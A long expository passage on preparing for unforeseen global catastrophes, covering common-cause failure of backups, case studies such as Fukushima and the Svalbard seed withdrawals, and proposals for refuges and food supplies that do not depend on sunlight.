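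The European Commission's Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 takes an all-hazards approach across 30 actions. These include minimum preparedness standards for essential services such as hospitals and telecommunications, larger stockpiles of critical goods, and advice to households to keep enough supplies for at least 72 hours. The household advice relies on help arriving by about the fourth day. Three days of food and water would help in a flood, a power failure or many kinds of attack, but would do almost nothing about a failed harvest.

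Planning of this kind is hard to evaluate. The recent strategies are mainly commitments and are too new to judge by results. Large disasters are rare and differ from one another, and nobody can rerun one without the plan to compare the outcomes. Britain's influenza strategy shows that a government can call a plan general when it isn't, though the masks could also be used against Covid-19 because they acted on an effect that the two diseases shared.

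### Baum's argument that both strategies need information

Some researchers think resilience works better than risk analysis, which estimates the probability and severity of harm, when the cause of a threat is unknown. Their favorite example is Venice during the plague. Linkov, Fox-Lent and colleagues (2014), in *Risk and resilience lessons from Venice*, argue that modern risk assessment would have failed there in the fourteenth century because nobody knew what caused the disease or how it spread. The Venetians instead managed the city as a system. They appointed guardians of public health, inspected and quarantined arrivals, and eventually built quarantine stations on nearby islands. According to the paper, these measures eventually slowed the plague and arguably stopped it.

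Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, disputes the general claim. He argues that neither risk analysis nor resilience analysis is possible for a completely unknown threat, because a planner with no information cannot tell which probabilities to assign or which capacities to build. Such threats are rare, however. The Venetians did not know about bacteria, but they knew that something was spreading from person to person and from ship to shore, and that was enough for them to use quarantine. Baum counts quarantine as both risk management and resilience.

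Baum makes a similar argument about threats that people call unquantifiable. A threat would be completely unquantifiable only if there were no information about its size or likelihood, and usually there is some. The Venetians could see that the plague was killing many people. Artificial intelligence far beyond human ability seems a more likely threat than powerful extraterrestrials, because people are working on AI. Critics also say that risk analysis looks at one component of a system at a time and neglects unlikely catastrophes. Baum accepts that this happens but regards it as bad practice, and he notes that some resilience work has the same faults.

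Baum's two other cases, superintelligent AI and extraterrestrials much more powerful than humanity, are more direct objections to relying on resilience. He writes that humanity could do little to become more resilient against an opponent vastly stronger than itself. Lowering the probability of the encounter may achieve more. That could mean not building superintelligent AI until its builders know how to make it safe, or not broadcasting signals into space, though humans have much less control over whether extraterrestrials come than over whether AI is built.

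These cases also complicate Wildavsky's rule. AI and extraterrestrials are both poorly understood, which under the rule would imply resilience, but both belong to the agency class, where an opponent can defeat a passive defense. A defender therefore needs to consider how a hazard would reach people as well as how much anyone knows about it.

The Venetian case supports Baum less than it first appears to. The Venetians had information about the plague because it had already arrived, and their measures came too late to prevent its first devastation. Later outbreaks were sporadic, but the 1630–31 outbreak still killed about a third of the city's population. Baum is probably right that defenders usually know something about a hazard, but when the hazard is new, they may learn what would help them too late.

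### Prepared for anything

In *Retrieval, Resilience, and Wild Planning*, the philosopher John Foster (2015) argues that the idea of general preparation is confused. He reasons that preparation has to focus on something, so being prepared for literally anything would mean being prepared for nothing, yet focusing on some dangers leaves people less ready for everything else. He adds that people tend to give high probabilities to the futures they are comfortable thinking about, and that believing they have covered the known dangers makes them more likely to be surprised by one they have not listed.

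Foster recommends "wild planning," a shared, unfocused alertness like that of a flock of animals or a military unit, which he thinks develops best in communities with a strong loyalty to home. He supports the idea with analogies but gives no example of a community that survived a disaster because of such alertness. Alertness might help people notice trouble early, but it would not provide food during several years without harvests.

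His logical point is correct about "anything," but it does not rule out general-purpose defense, because planners can prepare for an effect without knowing its cause. They still have to make assumptions. A planner who builds a grain store, for example, assumes that the harm will be hunger, so the store would be useless if people lost the wish to have children. The planner also has to assume how long the harm will last, since six months of grain will not get a city through a six-year winter. Other assumptions are that the grain will survive the event, that people will be able to reach it, cook it and agree on how to share it, and that nobody is trying to destroy it.

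Any of these assumptions could be wrong, but they are safer than a guess about the next hazard. People have always needed to eat, while the recognized threats to their food supply have changed several times in the past century.

Foster's worry about false confidence is harder to answer. Baum discusses the related danger that people who feel able to survive a catastrophe will try less hard to prevent it. Critics of civil defense feared this during the Cold War. Baum expects the effect to be small for global catastrophes, because most people find them too horrible to accept, but says that nobody has studied the question rigorously.

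Planners can check some of their assumptions in advance. They can switch off the electricity at a grain store for a day and see whether the staff can still open the doors, run the conveyors and find the delivery list. Such a test might show that the plan for a power failure exists only on computers, an example given by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues.

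## Backups, and why they fail together

If a grain store keeps its power-failure plan only on its computers, a power cut can make the plan unavailable when staff need it. This is a small example of common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several backups at once. People often respond to an unreliable safeguard by adding another, but the addition helps less if the same event can disable both.

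### What independence promises

Suppose a defender has n backups, and each fails with probability p when needed. If they are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that another fails, the chance that they all fail is pⁿ. Three independent backups that each fail 1 time in 100 would all fail 1 time in a million, and four would all fail 1 time in 100 million.

Engineers rely heavily on this rule. The sociologist John Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 how a computer made of unreliable vacuum tubes could be more reliable than its parts. The rule also lets manufacturers claim reliability that would take too long to test. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, wants the safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. An engineer who shows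 that each of two parts fails 1 time in 10,000 can square the figure and report that both fail 1 time in 100 million, provided that the parts are independent.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have several ways to correct the calculation when backups are not independent. The nuclear industry led this work, starting with a US reactor safety study in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. In the simplest method, the beta-factor model, a share β of each unit's failures comes from causes that strike every unit at once, and the rest happen independently. Then

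chance that all n fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If 5 percent of failures are shared, βp = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The other term, 0.0095³, adds less than one in a million. The three barriers therefore fail together about 5 times in 10,000, 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

| Identical barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5 percent of failures are shared |
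|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

A second barrier is well worth having, but adding a fourth reduces the chance of total failure by less than 0.2 percent. Extra barriers reduce only the chance that all the barriers fail independently, which is already negligible. Cutting β, the share of a barrier's failures that come from a shared cause, from 5 percent to 1 percent would make total failure about five times rarer.

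The beta factor model assumes that a common cause disables every unit in the group, as the software company PTC explains in *Beta Factor Model*. Real common causes sometimes disable only two units out of four, so the model can be too pessimistic about large groups, for which engineers have more detailed models.

Calculations based on the three layers of defense against extinction need a similar correction. Analysts can multiply the layers' chances of failure only if they estimate each chance assuming the earlier layers have failed. For instance, a government might be able to contain most epidemics, but not one that starts with a laboratory leak during a war that has also wrecked its hospitals.

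### The generators at Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off all outside power, and the generators started as intended, according to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* by TEPCO, the plant's owner. TEPCO had planned for a tsunami of 5.7 meters above the local reference level, and the main buildings of units 1 to 4 stood at 10 meters, but the tsunami that followed the earthquake reached 14 to 15 meters. These heights come from a presentation hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Italy.

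Ten of the generators stood in basements and needed cooling water from pumps on the shoreline. The other three were air-cooled and could run without the pumps, but the flood made two of them, serving units 2 and 4, useless because their switching equipment was in a basement. Only the air-cooled generator at unit 6 kept working. Operators used it to keep units 5 and 6 safe, while the fuel in units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

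If each generator had had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least 12 of the 13 would have been less than one in a billion trillion. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority later investigated the loss of one of unit 1's emergency power systems. It found that the voltage had failed at about the time the water reached the building, and concluded that flooding was the cause.

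The tsunami also hit a sister plant, Fukushima Daini, which had 12 generators. TEPCO's *The Current Statuses of Unit 1-4 Emergency Diesel Generators (D/G)* reports that the water flooded only three of them but left nine unusable, because it also flooded pumps and a power panel that the other six needed. A planner who only counted generators would have overlooked the equipment they shared.

### Twenty-seven programs, written separately

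Software does not flood or wear out, so it is a cleaner test of whether people who work separately make errors independently. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program from one specification, and the computer uses the answer that most versions give. This is meant to protect against programming errors, on the assumption that different programmers make different ones.

The computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two American universities the specification for part of a missile defense system, which had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. They accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran the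 27 accepted programs on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already checked thoroughly.

Of the 27 programs, 23 got more than 99.9 percent of the cases right, including six that never failed. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed on the same input. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia and one from California failed on the same input 325 times, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent.

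Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer remembered only one of these. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which researchers had already debugged in an earlier experiment. Separate teams of disaster planners might overlook the same hazard because it is hard to spot.

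The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming strongly criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But other researchers' experiments also found more shared failures than would be expected if versions failed independently. Downer interprets the experiments as showing that different designs are safer than identical copies, but less safe than truly independent ones would be.

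### Making backups different

The usual remedy is diversity, which means building backups that share as little as possible. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats components as likely to fail together if they share characteristics such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Defenders can vary each of these at extra expense.

Backups with different designs protect against a flaw in any one design. Aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite positioning, so a condition that causes an error in one instrument may not affect the others. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system lacked this variety on its first flight in 1996. Its computer and an identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because both generated a number too large to handle. Writing N versions of a program costs around N times as much as writing one. The Shape of Code's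 *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have greatly reduced this cost and that people are experimenting with multiple versions again, but versions written by one model may well share its mistakes.

Designs that look different can still have the same limits. Downer points out that a 20-pound swan will strain any engine whose designers planned for birds under 4 pounds, no matter how else the engines differ.

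Keeping backups in different locations protects against local disasters. In 1989, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 exploded and shrapnel cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, even though each had its own pumps, power sources and fluid. Keeping backups far apart means paying for more sites and staff, and the backups take longer to reach. Settlements beyond Earth would be an extreme and very expensive form of separation.

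Having different people work on each backup protects against a repeated mistake. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff checked all three engines and left the oil seals off every one. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft across oceans must now have different people do the same job on each engine. Buying from different suppliers protects against a bad batch of parts or a supplier's bankruptcy, but it requires extra spares and training. Two suppliers may also buy from the same subcontractor without their customers knowing.

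Diversity can also force a defender to accept worse components, because only one design can be the best. In the beta-factor model, this is sometimes worthwhile. If three different barriers each fail 1 time in 50 instead of 1 in 100, but share only 1 percent of their failures, they fail together about 2 times in 10,000, which is less than half as often as the three better, identical barriers. If they shared 3 percent of their failures, they would fail together more often than the identical ones. The break-even point is a shared fraction, β, of just under 2.5 percent, and defenders rarely know β that precisely.

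### How an extra backup can reduce safety

After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He argued more generally that redundancy, the engineering term for having backups, can reduce safety by adding complexity, letting people neglect their duties and encouraging them to take risks.

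Each added safeguard makes a system harder to understand and may introduce a fault that disables the whole system. An extra guard, for example, might be working for the attackers. In earlier research on American missile warning, Sagan found that false signals from safety devices and backup systems had nearly started nuclear wars.

Backups also hide faults. A broken backup causes no trouble while the main system works, so it can go unnoticed. In 1995, US regulators criticized the Boeing 737's rudder control because its backup part could fail silently and leave the aircraft one failure from disaster for long periods. Lapsed maintenance makes such faults more common. People may also check less carefully when they expect others to check, which Sagan calls "social shirking." Don Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's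 Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and apparently none noticed that some switches were upside down.

People take more risks when they trust a backup. NASA knew that the rubber seals on the space shuttle's boosters were unreliable, but each had a second seal behind it, and managers were confident that the second would hold if the first failed. In 1986, both failed and the shuttle Challenger was lost.

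A backup can also be dangerous. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on 1 flight in 10, and 1 in 10 of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8 percent per flight. With four it rises to about 3.9 percent, because the added chance of an explosion outweighs the added protection against losing every engine. Similarly, a second laboratory holding samples of a deadly virus protects the samples from loss but adds a place from which the virus could escape.

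Researchers dispute how often redundancy backfires. Sagan's model of shirking starts with one guard who is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84 percent effective, five are about 56 percent effective, and six are useless. Bunn's published reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value. The group's effectiveness then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly after that. If each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by only 5 percent, the group's effectiveness rises to nearly 100 percent. Larger forces also allow a two-person rule, under which no guard does a critical job alone. Bunn noted that no public data showed which curve was right, and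 proposed using mock attacks to find out.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found that common-cause failures could make extra guards harmful. Shirking wasted effort and made those failures worse, but greater risk-taking did not make the system backfire. This is only a simulation, but like the beta-factor arithmetic, it suggests that shared causes are the main problem.

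### The seeds from Aleppo

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, on a Norwegian island in the Arctic, is a backup that people have used in an emergency. Gene banks, which store seeds for plant breeders and researchers, send duplicates there in case they lose the originals. One of them, the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA), kept its collection in Aleppo, Syria. It had sent more than 100,000 samples to the vault by the time war broke out in 2011, and kept sending them until 2014. According to Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission From Syria to Svalbard*, ICARDA sent copies of 83 percent of its collection to the vault in all, and another 13,939 samples to Turkey.

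ICARDA says that about 141,000 seed samples were still in safe storage in Aleppo despite the war, but its staff could no longer grow fresh seed from them or send any to breeders. In September 2015, ICARDA became the first organization to withdraw seeds from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault. The vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* records that 38,073 samples arrived in the two countries in good condition and that staff had sown them by November. ICARDA made a second, larger withdrawal in 2017, and later a third.

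By its third withdrawal from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, ICARDA had sent back 42,729 samples of new seed, according to the vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished*. Botany One's *Syrian seed rescue a triumph of international cooperation* (2020) reports that by the end of 2019, staff had regrown more than 83,000 samples well enough for other users to request them.

This backup worked because the vault and the gene bank were in different countries and under different management, so they shared almost nothing that a war in Syria could damage. The depositors only had to assume that a disaster in Aleppo would probably not also strike the Arctic, so they did not need to predict the war. But the seeds were copies, so a new crop disease could have attacked plants grown from either collection. Recovery also took years and depended on aircraft, trained staff and farmland in two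 peaceful countries, which might not be available after a global catastrophe.

### What nobody can measure

For familiar equipment, engineers can estimate β, the fraction of a barrier's failures that it shares with the others, from records of past failures. They need a great many records to show that barriers are nearly independent. If three barriers each fail 1 time in 100, their combined failure rate is within a factor of two of the one in a million expected under independence only if β is at most 0.01 percent. To be 95 percent confident of that, an engineer would have to observe about 30,000 failures without finding a shared one, which means roughly three million trials of a barrier.

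In a similar problem worked through for NASA, Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, supposed that each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so that two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If shared failures actually happened once in 10 million hours, testers could run the programs for 100 years and probably never see one. Experiments can therefore reveal dependence between backups but cannot confirm independence at the levels of reliability that matter most.

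Tests cover only the conditions that occur during them, however many are run. A Boeing 747 can fly on one of its four engines, and before 1982 the aviation industry thought the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. That June, a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and all four engines stopped. They restarted after the aircraft had glided down out of the cloud, and it landed safely in Jakarta. The industry's figures may have been accurate for every cause that engineers had considered, but those causes did not include volcanic ash.

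An unforeseen shared cause adds its own probability to the total. If something nobody has thought of disables all three barriers 1 time in 1,000, they fail together about 15 times in 10,000 instead of 5, and more barriers of the same kind won't help. A planner who calls backups independent is therefore predicting that no event, known or unknown, can disable them all. Planners often choose backups to avoid predicting hazards, but they still have to make this prediction, with no record to base it on.

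Planners who cannot foresee a catastrophe can still list what their backups share, including places, suppliers, staff, power sources, software and the designers' assumptions, and then change the backups so that they share less. The list would be very long for several copies of one AI system. Each shared item that planners eliminate removes one way for a single event to disable all the backups, even if nobody ever learns what that event would have been.

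## Refuges and the capacity to rebuild

A refuge is a place stocked and separated so that a group inside can survive a catastrophe outside and later rebuild. Eight billion people share one atmosphere and a network of flights that can carry a disease to most large cities within days, so a refuge works as a backup for the species only if its residents share very little with everyone else.

A refuge must keep out whatever is killing people outside and supply its residents with food, air and power until the danger passes. It needs enough residents to start a population again, and they must be inside before the danger reaches them. They must then leave at the right time and be able to live on what they find outside. If a refuge fails at any one of these, meeting the others won't help. Nick Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, mentions that Mount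 Weather, one of the bunkers that the US government built to keep itself running after a nuclear attack, began as an all-male facility, so its occupants might have survived a war but could not have started a new population.

### Jebari's staffed shelter

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Karim Jebari (2014) proposed a refuge specifically for hazards that nobody has listed, which he calls "black swan extinction events." Probabilistic risk analysis cannot deal with these events because it needs a fixed set of possible outcomes. Engineers face a similar problem on a smaller scale, since complex systems such as nuclear plants tend to fail through unforeseen circumstances, imperfect theory, unexpectedly heavy loads or human error. Jebari borrows two of the methods engineers use to protect against such failures without knowing which will occur.

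A safety factor is the ratio between the load a structure can bear and the maximum load allowed on it. If calculations show that a bridge can hold 100 tons, a limit of 50 tons gives a safety factor of 2. The margin helps whether the trouble is rust, bad steel or a mistake in the calculations. Humanity's large numbers, wide spread and diversity can be seen as a safety factor too. If farmers all buy the same fast-growing breed, one unknown pathogen could kill all their animals. Jebari thinks human diversity probably offers similar protection, but that nobody can tell in advance which kind will matter.

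Safety barriers are separate obstacles, each sufficient on its own, such as a fortress's moat and walls. They should differ as much as possible and fail independently. This is demanding because even a small share of failures with a common cause quickly cancels the benefit of extra backups. As a last barrier, Jebari proposes isolated, self-sufficient underground shelters, perhaps in old mines or disused bunkers.

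Each refuge would hold about 150 people, a number taken from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many stable relationships one person can keep up. Residents would be between 18 and 40, with a balance of men and women, and frozen embryos would add genetic variety. A lottery like the one for American jury service would draft ordinary citizens for about a year. A few engineers, doctors, psychologists and horticulturalists would live alongside them.

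People would have to live in the shelter all the time because latecomers might already be infected. Jebari imagines an engineered microbe that spreads through the air, kills many of those it infects, and becomes infectious long before it causes symptoms. By the time anyone knew about it, some of the people running for the shelter would be carrying it. Permanent staffing also helps against unforeseeable hazards in general, because the crew is already inside even if nobody outside recognizes the danger in time.

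The yearly change of crew is a weak point. Jebari would quarantine newcomers for at least a few weeks, but some diseases could outlast that. Suppose a disease spreads unnoticed for six months and can hide in a person for longer than a one-month quarantine. A new crew could bring it in if they began quarantine after it started to spread and entered the shelter before anyone noticed it. Those entry dates span five months, so with one handover a year, the chance that it falls in that period is about 42 percent. Two shelters that changed crews on the same day would be exposed together. If their handovers were six months apart, at least one would escape, because both dates cannot fall within the same five months. To schedule the handovers, a planner needs only a guess at how long a disease could go unnoticed, though one that went unnoticed for more than seven months could still reach both shelters.

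Jebari wants the shelter to last at least a few decades, so residents would grow crops without soil, raise fish and get power from a small nuclear reactor. One reactor design he mentions would run for 30 years without refueling. That is too short for one of his examples, the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon encased in cobalt that the explosion makes radioactive. He estimates that contaminated areas would stay deadly for about 60 years, even though the cobalt loses half its radioactivity about every 5.3 years and would have only about 2 percent left after 30.

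Reopening is the least developed part of the plan. Residents could seal the door from inside, and the location would be a state secret. But they might rush out to find their families, so Jebari suggests either a temporary automatic lock, triggered by something like a dramatic fall in share prices, or a rule that a majority must agree to open the door. Share prices would be a poor trigger, because they crashed in 1987 without any catastrophe and would not fall before an unseen asteroid hit. Jebari accepts that too little is known about how people would react, and expects the yearly crews to provide evidence. The experience of Biosphere 2, a sealed experimental habitat in Arizona, was discouraging, as its crew ran short of food and oxygen and suffered depression and factional quarrels.

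Jebari compares the cost of the shelter with that of a nuclear submarine, which carries 155 people and costs about $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the shelter would be far cheaper than a colony on the Moon. A research institute in Washington estimated that a lunar base for four people would cost $35 billion to build and $7.35 billion a year to run. Jebari assumes that repopulating Earth would take at least 80 colonists, 20 times as many, which would raise the cost to $700 billion plus about $150 billion a year. A larger base might cost less per person, but he considers the original estimate optimistic, and it leaves out the industry a self-sufficient colony would need.

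Shelters are still an expensive way to save the living. A $2 billion shelter for 150 people costs about $13 million per person, and it saves them only if the catastrophe happens. Jebari and Beckstead both acknowledge that the argument for building one depends on the value of the generations who could follow. Someone who gives those generations little weight has almost no reason to pay for a shelter.

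### Hanson's refuges and their tickets

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson tried to estimate how much a refuge could matter. Deaths in wars roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that a war kills more than s people is proportional to 1/s^0.41. Because the exponent is so small, most of the expected deaths come from the very largest wars. But no war has killed most of humanity, so Hanson had to guess how the curve continues at that scale.

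If people differ little in their ability to survive, the curve implies roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that kills everyone. If they differ a lot, through distance, wealth, health or stored supplies, Hanson uses a gentler formula:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

Here S is the severity of the disaster, T the world's population and D the number of deaths. When S is much larger than T, the number of survivors, T − D, is about T²/S. The chance that fewer than s people survive is then proportional to s^0.41, and the yearly chance that everyone dies falls below 1 in 3 million. The two assumptions fit the same data but lead to estimates about 3,000 times apart.

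Refuges matter mainly in the second case, where a disaster might leave humanity just above or just below the number of people it needs to survive. Hanson assumes this number is 100 people living close together. Halving that number would cut the chance of extinction by about 25 percent (0.5^0.41 ≈ 0.75). A refuge might reduce the risk as much by keeping a few dozen more people alive and together.

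*Refuge Markets*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a refuge with 80 residents: 40 expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, 10 technicians and 30 amateurs. It would open every six months for supplies and new people. The amateurs would hold tickets that people could buy years ahead and trade. Nobody can collect on an ordinary bet that the world will end, but a place in a refuge would stay valuable almost until the end, so its price could show how worried traders were.

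Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* describes a cheaper, $2 million shelter that would keep 36 people alive for 4 years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. Near each shelter would stand an equally plain hotel that offered little protection. Interest rates and local wealth should affect the prices of both shelter and hotel tickets, so the number of hotel tickets needed to buy one shelter ticket for a given date would indicate how much people feared a disaster then. Organizers could also sell tickets valid only if a government adopted a certain policy, such as a geoengineering program, to see whether traders thought it would raise the risk.

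Jebari objected that Hanson's shelters would not be staffed continuously and might hold too few people to repopulate Earth. Hanson's blog version does have permanent residents, but bringing in ticket holders every six months gives a slow disease more chances to enter than Jebari's yearly handover. Tickets would also be worth little if buyers expected those in charge not to honor them in a crisis, though Hanson thinks a substantial chance of admission is enough to keep prices informative. The market would give no warning of a hazard that no trader had thought of, though the shelter might still protect its residents from it.

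### The refuges that already exist

Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will occur, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilization recover when people outside could not do so without them. He thinks the last condition is the hardest to meet, because so many other people are already well placed to survive.

Switzerland has about 300,000 communal bunkers, which contain four and a half months of food. By one account, as of 2011 they could hold the country's whole population of 7.6 million, with a million places to spare. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, each typically carrying over 100 people and able to stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already live without modern technology, and their isolation protects them from diseases that spread through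 trade and travel.

Beckstead reviewed the catastrophes that other writers had proposed and found few that a refuge alone could solve. Some, such as hostile AI, would defeat any refuge, and others, such as earthquakes, would leave plenty of survivors without one. Even an all-out nuclear war would not kill everyone immediately. A 1979 US government study estimated that 35 to 77 percent of Americans would die in the first 30 days. That left engineered pandemics and cobalt bombs as the catastrophes that might kill everyone outside a refuge. A pandemic would have to reach isolated peoples, perhaps because someone deliberately sprayed the pathogen on them from aircraft. There was no public record of anyone building a cobalt bomb, and according to one early analysis, its radioactive material probably could not spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

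Beckstead sees more promise for refuges in two slower disasters. In a global famine, there might be enough food for some people to survive but not for everyone, and fighting or equal sharing could leave nobody with enough. A secret, well-stocked refuge might avoid both. After a social collapse, survivors might have skills, tools and food scattered among them, while a refuge would have all of these in one organized group. But he points out that an armed group that seized a few grain elevators might do just as well.

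This leaves hazards that are on nobody's list, which Jebari's shelter was meant for. Beckstead concedes that he can't rule them out but expects them to resemble the known ones, and refuges would make little difference in most of those. That is a reasonable default, but it rests on about 14 kinds of catastrophe that people had already described. Among existing refuges, submarines and Swiss bunkers run out of food within months, and isolated peoples have no defense against a poison or disease carried by wind, water or birds. All of them might fail against a hazard that reached everywhere and lasted a few years, but a sealed shelter with decades of supplies might survive it. Nobody knows whether such a hazard is likely enough to justify spending billions of dollars on a shelter.

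Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, think the useful range is wider. They use asteroids as a rough guide. Those about 10 kilometers wide are some 30 times rarer than those 1 kilometer wide, and 100-kilometer ones are another 30 times rarer. If refuges make the difference only at the middle size, they would matter in about 3 percent of impacts, while about 0.1 percent would kill everyone regardless. Because such events get rarer so quickly as they get larger, one that people could survive in refuges is much more likely than one that would kill everyone. But they say some hazards don't follow this pattern, and they think no refuge could protect people from a malicious superintelligence.

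### Islands, submarines and the Moon

Islands are cheaper because people already live on them. Turchin and Green report in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that quarantine prevented any deaths from the 1918 influenza in American Samoa and New Caledonia. They look for a remote, fertile island with a harbor, a mountain to escape tsunamis, and ideally between 100 and 1,000 people. They particularly favor Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It is 3,000 kilometers from Réunion and has no airport, about 45 residents at a research station, and about 3,000 sheep. But it has no large trees, so survivors without another way to build ships could be stranded there permanently.

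Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2020), in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, compared island nations by how well they might survive a pandemic and help civilization recover. They left open how quickly a country could close its borders, which may matter more than anything in the ranking, since closing too late would let the disease in. They also suggested that part of a country, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island, might be a better refuge than the whole.

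*Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2023) also assesses how island nations would fare in a nuclear winter. According to *No Place to Hide?*, Australia, New Zealand and Iceland had the best prospects, partly because they could feed themselves. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands grow a large food surplus but could not keep an industrial society going without trade. The sea reduces the cooling around islands but does not prevent it. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* cites estimates that a severe nuclear winter could cool New Zealand by up to 5 °C and that its crop yields could fall by 8 to 61 percent across a range of scenarios. A 3 °C drop would delay the wheat harvest in Canterbury by about 40 days, and in the far south grain might not ripen at all.

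Submarines can avoid most disasters on the surface. Turchin and Green propose converting old American missile submarines into refuges. Replacing a submarine's 24 missiles, at 59 tons each, would free 1,416 tons for supplies, enough to last 155 people five years at 5 kilograms each per day. But the longest known underwater voyages have lasted about three months, and Turchin and Green think a hull could probably go no more than five years without docking. The conversion would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. More women would have to serve aboard, and the crew would need an island to land on afterwards.

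| Refuge | People | Duration | Rough cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed underground shelter | About 150 | A few decades | $2–20 billion | Diseases that outlast quarantine; contamination that outlasts the reactor |
| Small shelter with tickets | 36 | 4 years | $2 million | Diseases that ticket holders bring in |
| Swiss public bunkers | About 8.6 million | 4.5 months | Already built | Long winters; people infected before they enter |
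| Converted submarine | 155 | 5 years at most | $0.1–1 billion | Anything that leaves no usable harbor |
| Kerguelen | 45 at present | Indefinite | No estimate | Diseases that birds carry; sudden, violent disasters |
| New Zealand | 4.7 million | Indefinite | Already settled | Infected arrivals by air; eruptions |
| Moon colony | 80 | Indefinite if self-sufficient | $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year | Ill health in low gravity; equipment failures |

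A settlement beyond Earth would offer the greatest separation, even from events that ruined the whole planet's surface. But nobody knows whether children could develop normally in the Moon's weak gravity, or in that of Mars, which is about a third of Earth's. Turchin and Green estimate that a space refuge would cost upwards of $1 trillion and note that its residents would eventually have to come back, because nobody has solved the problem of self-sufficiency. Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, argue that "surface independence," the ability to live without relying on conditions at Earth's surface, matters most. A colony that needs regular deliveries from Earth does not fully have it. An underground or underwater refuge can provide it for a limited time at a much lower price.

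### Feeding survivors without sun or industry

If a society can feed millions of people after its harvests fail, fewer people need refuges, and an underground refuge for a few hundred matters less. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce proposed ways to make food without sunlight, such as growing mushrooms on wood and bacteria on natural gas.

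*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines this in the United States, chosen because it is probably among the countries best able to cope. One of the most scalable options was growing edible bacteria on natural gas, which companies already do on a small scale, mostly for animal feed. The report concludes that feeding the country with industrial food seems feasible with some warning. Warning matters because existing food stocks would have to last while people built the factories. The report therefore recommends building larger food reserves, planning how to scale up production, and finding ordinary markets for such foods beforehand.

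The diet would probably be adequate. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* looked for balanced diets made from cheap foods that people could produce in a nuclear winter with current technology. Assuming an effective response and a rapid increase in production, it found no life-threatening deficiencies, even in the most extreme scenarios, although some micronutrients might run short.

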